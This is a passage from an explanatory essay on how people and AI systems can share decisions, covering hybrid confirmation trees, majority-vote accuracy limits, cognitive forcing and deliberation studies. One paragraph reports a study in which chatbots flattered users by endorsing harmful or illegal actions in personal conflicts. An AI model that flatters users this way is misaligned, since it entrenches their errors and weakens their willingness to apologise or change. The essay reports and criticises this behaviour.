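Berger and colleagues propose an alternative to advice, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides. This way, a person always approves the final answer without the AI influencing anyone's judgment.

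They simulated the procedure from existing data instead of running it live. For each case, they took judgments people had made without AI, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. The cases included skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, faked videos, news headlines, online reviews and criminal defendants.

The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 on average). In four of the ten, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the experiments that also tested AI advice with explanations, the procedure did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results were on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, so the second person was little better than guessing.

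The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, while advisees accepted 34% of its correct advice. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers sided with it in 53% of disagreements, and advisees accepted 20% of its advice. The procedure therefore reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. These averages give a d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, of about 0.48 for tie-breakers and 0.43 for advisees. Most of the improvement came from accepting the AI's answer more often, which helped because the AI was right 77% of the time.

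By the same averages, two people and the AI together did about as well as the AI would have done alone. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong and the first person was right, and the tie-breaker corrected the AI in 47% of those, or about 6. In about 21 of every 100, the AI was right and the first person was wrong, and the tie-breaker overturned the AI in 29% of those, also about 6.

### When the AI does better alone

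Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and that all their errors are independent. The procedure amounts to a majority vote of three. It gives the right answer if both people are right, or if exactly one of them is right and so is the AI:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Suppose two people who are each right 70% of the time take a majority vote with an AI, and all three make errors independently. If the AI is 80% accurate, the vote is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. If the AI is 90% accurate, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

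The vote differs from the AI's answer only when both people contradict the AI. That helps when both people are right and the AI is wrong, which has probability p²(1 − a), and does harm when both are wrong and the AI is right, which has probability (1 − p)²a. The procedure therefore beats the AI alone only while

a < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The limit is 69% for people who are right 60% of the time, 84.5% for those who are right 70% of the time, 94% for 80% and almost 99% for 90%. It is also the probability that two such people are correct when they agree, so they should overrule an AI only if that probability is higher than the AI's accuracy.

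The procedure beats a single unaided person whenever the AI is better than a coin toss, and it beats a vote of three people whenever the AI is more accurate than each of them. An organisation that cannot let an AI decide alone could therefore gain from the procedure even when the AI's accuracy is well above the limit.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied the procedure to six datasets. It was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even in predicting rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people.

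### What moves the limit

The real results fell short of the formula mainly because of shared errors. Berger and colleagues found that people agreed with each other, and with the AI, more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Suppose two people are each right in 70 of 100 cases but tend to make the same mistakes, so both are wrong in 15 cases instead of 9. Both are then right in 55 cases, and they disagree on 30. An 80% accurate AI settles 24 of those 30 correctly, for a total of 79, which is now worse than the AI alone. The limit above which the AI does better alone has fallen from 84.5% to 79% accuracy.

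A more skilled tie-breaker raises the limit. If the first person is right with probability p and the tie-breaker with probability t, the procedure beats the AI while

a / (1 − a) < [p / (1 − p)] × [t / (1 − t)]

With p = 70% and t = 90%, the right-hand side is 21, so the AI must be more than 95.5% accurate to do better alone. The table compares this with the other arrangements for a first person who is right 70% of the time.

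| AI's accuracy alone | Person who accepts 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong | Tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time | Tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.4% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 79.0% | 88.9% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 80.0% | 90.6% | 96.7% |

In the simulations, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better than with ordinary advice when a top performer broke their ties, and about one point worse when another low performer did. Only a minority of cases need a tie-breaker, so a hospital could reserve its best diagnosticians for those cases.

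Another way to keep people useful is to make it harder for them to overrule the AI. If four people, each right 70% of the time, can overrule a 95% accurate AI only when they all disagree with it, they correct 1.2 of its errors per 100 cases and overturn 0.8 of its right answers. That net gain of less than half a case takes the work of up to four people, and shared errors could easily eliminate it.

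Facts that only people have can matter much more. Choudhary and colleagues (2023), cited by Berger and colleagues, argued that people and AI together are most likely to outperform either alone when a decision needs both the AI's data and human experience. A child protection worker who tells the team about a recent change in the family makes everyone more likely to be right. If people with such knowledge are right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case, discussing those cases is worthwhile until the AI is right almost 99% of the time on them.

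The limit applies to each kind of case separately, so an AI's average accuracy may not show where people still help, as in the earlier example where all the AI's errors fell on one kind of case. If an organisation does not know which cases these are, most of the times its staff overrule the AI, the AI will be right.

The formula also assumes a silent vote, while people in a real discussion can give reasons and change their minds. With the 90% accurate AI, both people contradict it in 13 of 100 cases, and a vote overrules it in all 13, although it is right in 8. If they also discussed the AI's reasons, the group would match the AI's accuracy as long as both people gave way in about 40% of those 8 cases and in none of the other 5. With a 95% accurate AI, they would have to give way in about 71% of the cases where they both contradict it and it is right, and again never where it is wrong. Discussion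 could also help in the 4 cases where only one person sees that the 90% accurate AI is wrong, if that person can convince the other.

So discussion can beat the vote only if it makes people more selective, which it did not do for the groups judging defendants.

### Judging first, planted errors and an AI that argues

Several other procedures aim to make people think harder about advice by interrupting them before they can accept it automatically. These procedures, called *cognitive forcing*, include having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. But three forcing measures failed to reduce bias when 373 people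 judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective measures for reducing it frustrating or cumbersome.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can protect people from wrong advice, but it can also make them reject too much correct advice. As the table shows, a person who holds on to their own answers as firmly as people in Berger and colleagues' datasets would reach only 79% accuracy with a 95% accurate AI. The person's first answer is more useful if the organisation compares it with the AI's and passes disagreements to someone else, instead of asking the same person to reconsider.

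Many teams discuss only disagreements, as screening programmes do in arbitration. This saves time, but a smaller share of the disagreements is worth discussing as the AI improves. In the running example, the AI is right in 63% of the disagreements when it is 80% accurate and in 89% when it is 95% accurate. A panel that treats each disagreement with the better AI as an open question will spend most of its time on the person's mistakes and may adopt some of them. Discussing only disagreements also misses cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, this happens in 6 of every 100 cases with the 80% AI but only 1.5 with the 95% AI.

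An organisation can also plant test cases, where it knows the right answer and shows a wrong recommendation. These directly measure how often people follow wrong advice. They also make errors seem less rare, so people probably watch for them more closely. But they may make people suspicious of right recommendations too, much as the radiologists who read a set with many cancers recalled more healthy women. None of the studies described here tested planted errors in AI advice.

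Suppose planted test cases raise the share of a 99% accurate AI's errors that people catch from 30% to 60%, but also lead people to overturn one more right answer in every 100. The planted cases would prevent 0.3 errors per 100 cases and cause about 1. That is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer, which may be true for missed cancers. The organisation should also plant right recommendations that look odd, because people will learn to reject surprises if every surprising recommendation in the tests is wrong.

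In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had people argue with an AI instead of with each other. They asked 153 people to predict whether applicants would get into graduate school. Some worked alone, and others made a prediction and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. A third group rated how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, helped or hurt the applicant, then saw the AI's ratings and discussed the differences with it. The AI could change its ratings, and changed them more when its prediction was uncertain and the person's argument was strong.

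The researchers chose cases that were hard for both people and the AI, which was right on half of them. People who discussed their differences with the AI followed 47% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 65% among people who only saw explanations. They rejected 32% of its correct recommendations, compared with 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. The discussion group was right 59.8% of the time, and the explanation group 52.4%. Neither group was detectably more accurate than people working alone.

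A decision took a median of 236 seconds with discussion, 33 with explanations and 23 alone. By a rough calculation, each additional right decision took about 45 minutes. The AI favoured applicants from the United States and marked down those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people who discussed cases with it noticed a bias through these conversations.

Ma and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for a more accurate AI. If people kept following right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, the advantage of discussion would disappear once the AI was right about 86% of the time. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on the small difference in under-reliance between the groups. Under the same assumption, with an AI that was right 95% of the time, people who discussed the cases would get about 67% right, 2 points less than people who only saw explanations. It is clearer that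 neither group would come near the AI's accuracy.

### What the assistant itself can do

An AI's expressions of doubt can help people decide when to involve others. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to over-rely on wrong answers that include phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording.

Human discussion can be worthwhile even when the AI's average accuracy is above the limit, if the AI says when it is unsure. Suppose a 90% accurate AI expresses doubt on 20 of 100 cases and is right on 12 of those and on 78 of the other 80. If two people who are each right 70% of the time take a majority vote with the AI on the 20 doubtful cases and accept its other answers, they get 92.8 right. If they vote on all 100, they get 86.8. This works only if the AI is less accurate on the cases where it expresses doubt. If it adds a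 warning to every answer, people can't tell which ones to check and will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

The same goes for suggestions to consult a person. Ending every medical answer with "Ask a doctor" does not tell the user when a doctor is needed. A more useful assistant would name the missing fact and who might have it, such as the nurse who saw the patient that morning. The studies described here did not test whether people follow such suggestions or decide better when they do.

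Assistants can also disagree with the user, but they often don't. Stanford (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which chatbots were overly agreeable about personal conflicts, often endorsing what users had done even when it was harmful or illegal. The researchers had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that affirmed them or one that did not, according to the radio station WUOT (2026). Those who talked to the affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Users still preferred the agreeable AI, so companies that follow user ratings have a reason to keep it agreeable.

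AI advice may make people overconfident. In a 2026 Michigan study of 482 adults, an AI's agreement raised people's confidence, but its disagreement did not lower it. A person who is right 70% of the time should be about 90% confident when an independent 80% accurate AI agrees, and about 37% confident in their own answer when it disagrees. Someone who raises their confidence when the AI agrees, but neither lowers it nor changes their answer when the AI disagrees, will be about 83% confident on average and still right only 70% of the time. They may then see less reason to ask a colleague when the AI disagrees, even though its disagreement is a reason to ask.

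OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses some of this by telling them to express uncertainty and not to flatter users or always agree with them. In October 2025 the company added a section telling models to support people's connections with others and not to encourage emotional reliance. That section concerns loneliness more than professional judgment, where the harder question is whether an accurate assistant should encourage people to rely on it. Discouraging reliance in every case would make decisions worse whenever the AI is more accurate than the people it advises.

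### Reasons to keep people deciding that do not depend on accuracy

If two people who are each right 70% of the time take a majority vote with a 95% accurate AI, the group gets about 89 of 100 cases right, while the AI alone gets 95. Anyone who wants people to keep deciding must either show that the AI is less accurate in practice or give a reason that justifies about six more wrong decisions per 100 cases.

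Some reasons for keeping human discussion seem unrelated to accuracy but are about accuracy later on. Berger and colleagues worry that people who always receive AI advice may lose their skills, and suggest keeping human and AI judgments separate to prevent this. Losing those skills matters mainly because people could no longer catch the AI's errors or take over when it fails. An organisation can weigh that risk against the errors people make now. It could also let people practise on past cases, where their mistakes harm nobody.

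Accountability is a different kind of reason to keep people involved. Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically accountable, and that their procedure preserves this because a person approves every decision. A patient may reasonably want someone who can explain the decision and will bear consequences for it. But Elish is concerned that this person will be blamed for errors they could not control. The hospital that chose the system could answer for it instead, as it does for other equipment. Which is better depends partly on whether the person can do anything the hospital cannot, such as refuse a plainly unjust decision.

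People may also want to decide because decisions involve values as well as facts. A screening programme has to choose how many healthy women it will recall to find one more cancer, and accuracy measures alone can't determine that number. But people can make this choice in advance because, as Berger and colleagues point out, an organisation can set an AI's threshold to avoid either missed cases or false alarms. Setting the threshold after open discussion makes the trade-off explicit and applies it to everyone in the same way, whereas panels that decide case by case may treat similar women differently. The argument for deciding case by case is stronger when people's values differ, as when one patient would accept a risky operation and another would not. The patient's own choice then matters more than the doctors' discussion.

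Many people prefer that a person make serious decisions about them. If a decision affects only them, they can choose a human decision-maker over a more accurate AI, provided they know how much accuracy they are giving up. That choice is harder to justify when a mistake would harm someone else. For example, parents might prefer a sympathetic panel to a risk score, but their child would suffer if the panel overlooked danger.

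Discussion can have several benefits even when it does not decide the case. A team could follow the AI and meet afterwards to review a sample of its decisions, including some that turned out badly. Newcomers would still learn from their colleagues, managers could still work out what a prediction means for their plans, and the team might find a kind of case the AI handles badly. Such meetings take time but do not make the decisions less accurate. They do not replace listening to a family before the decision.
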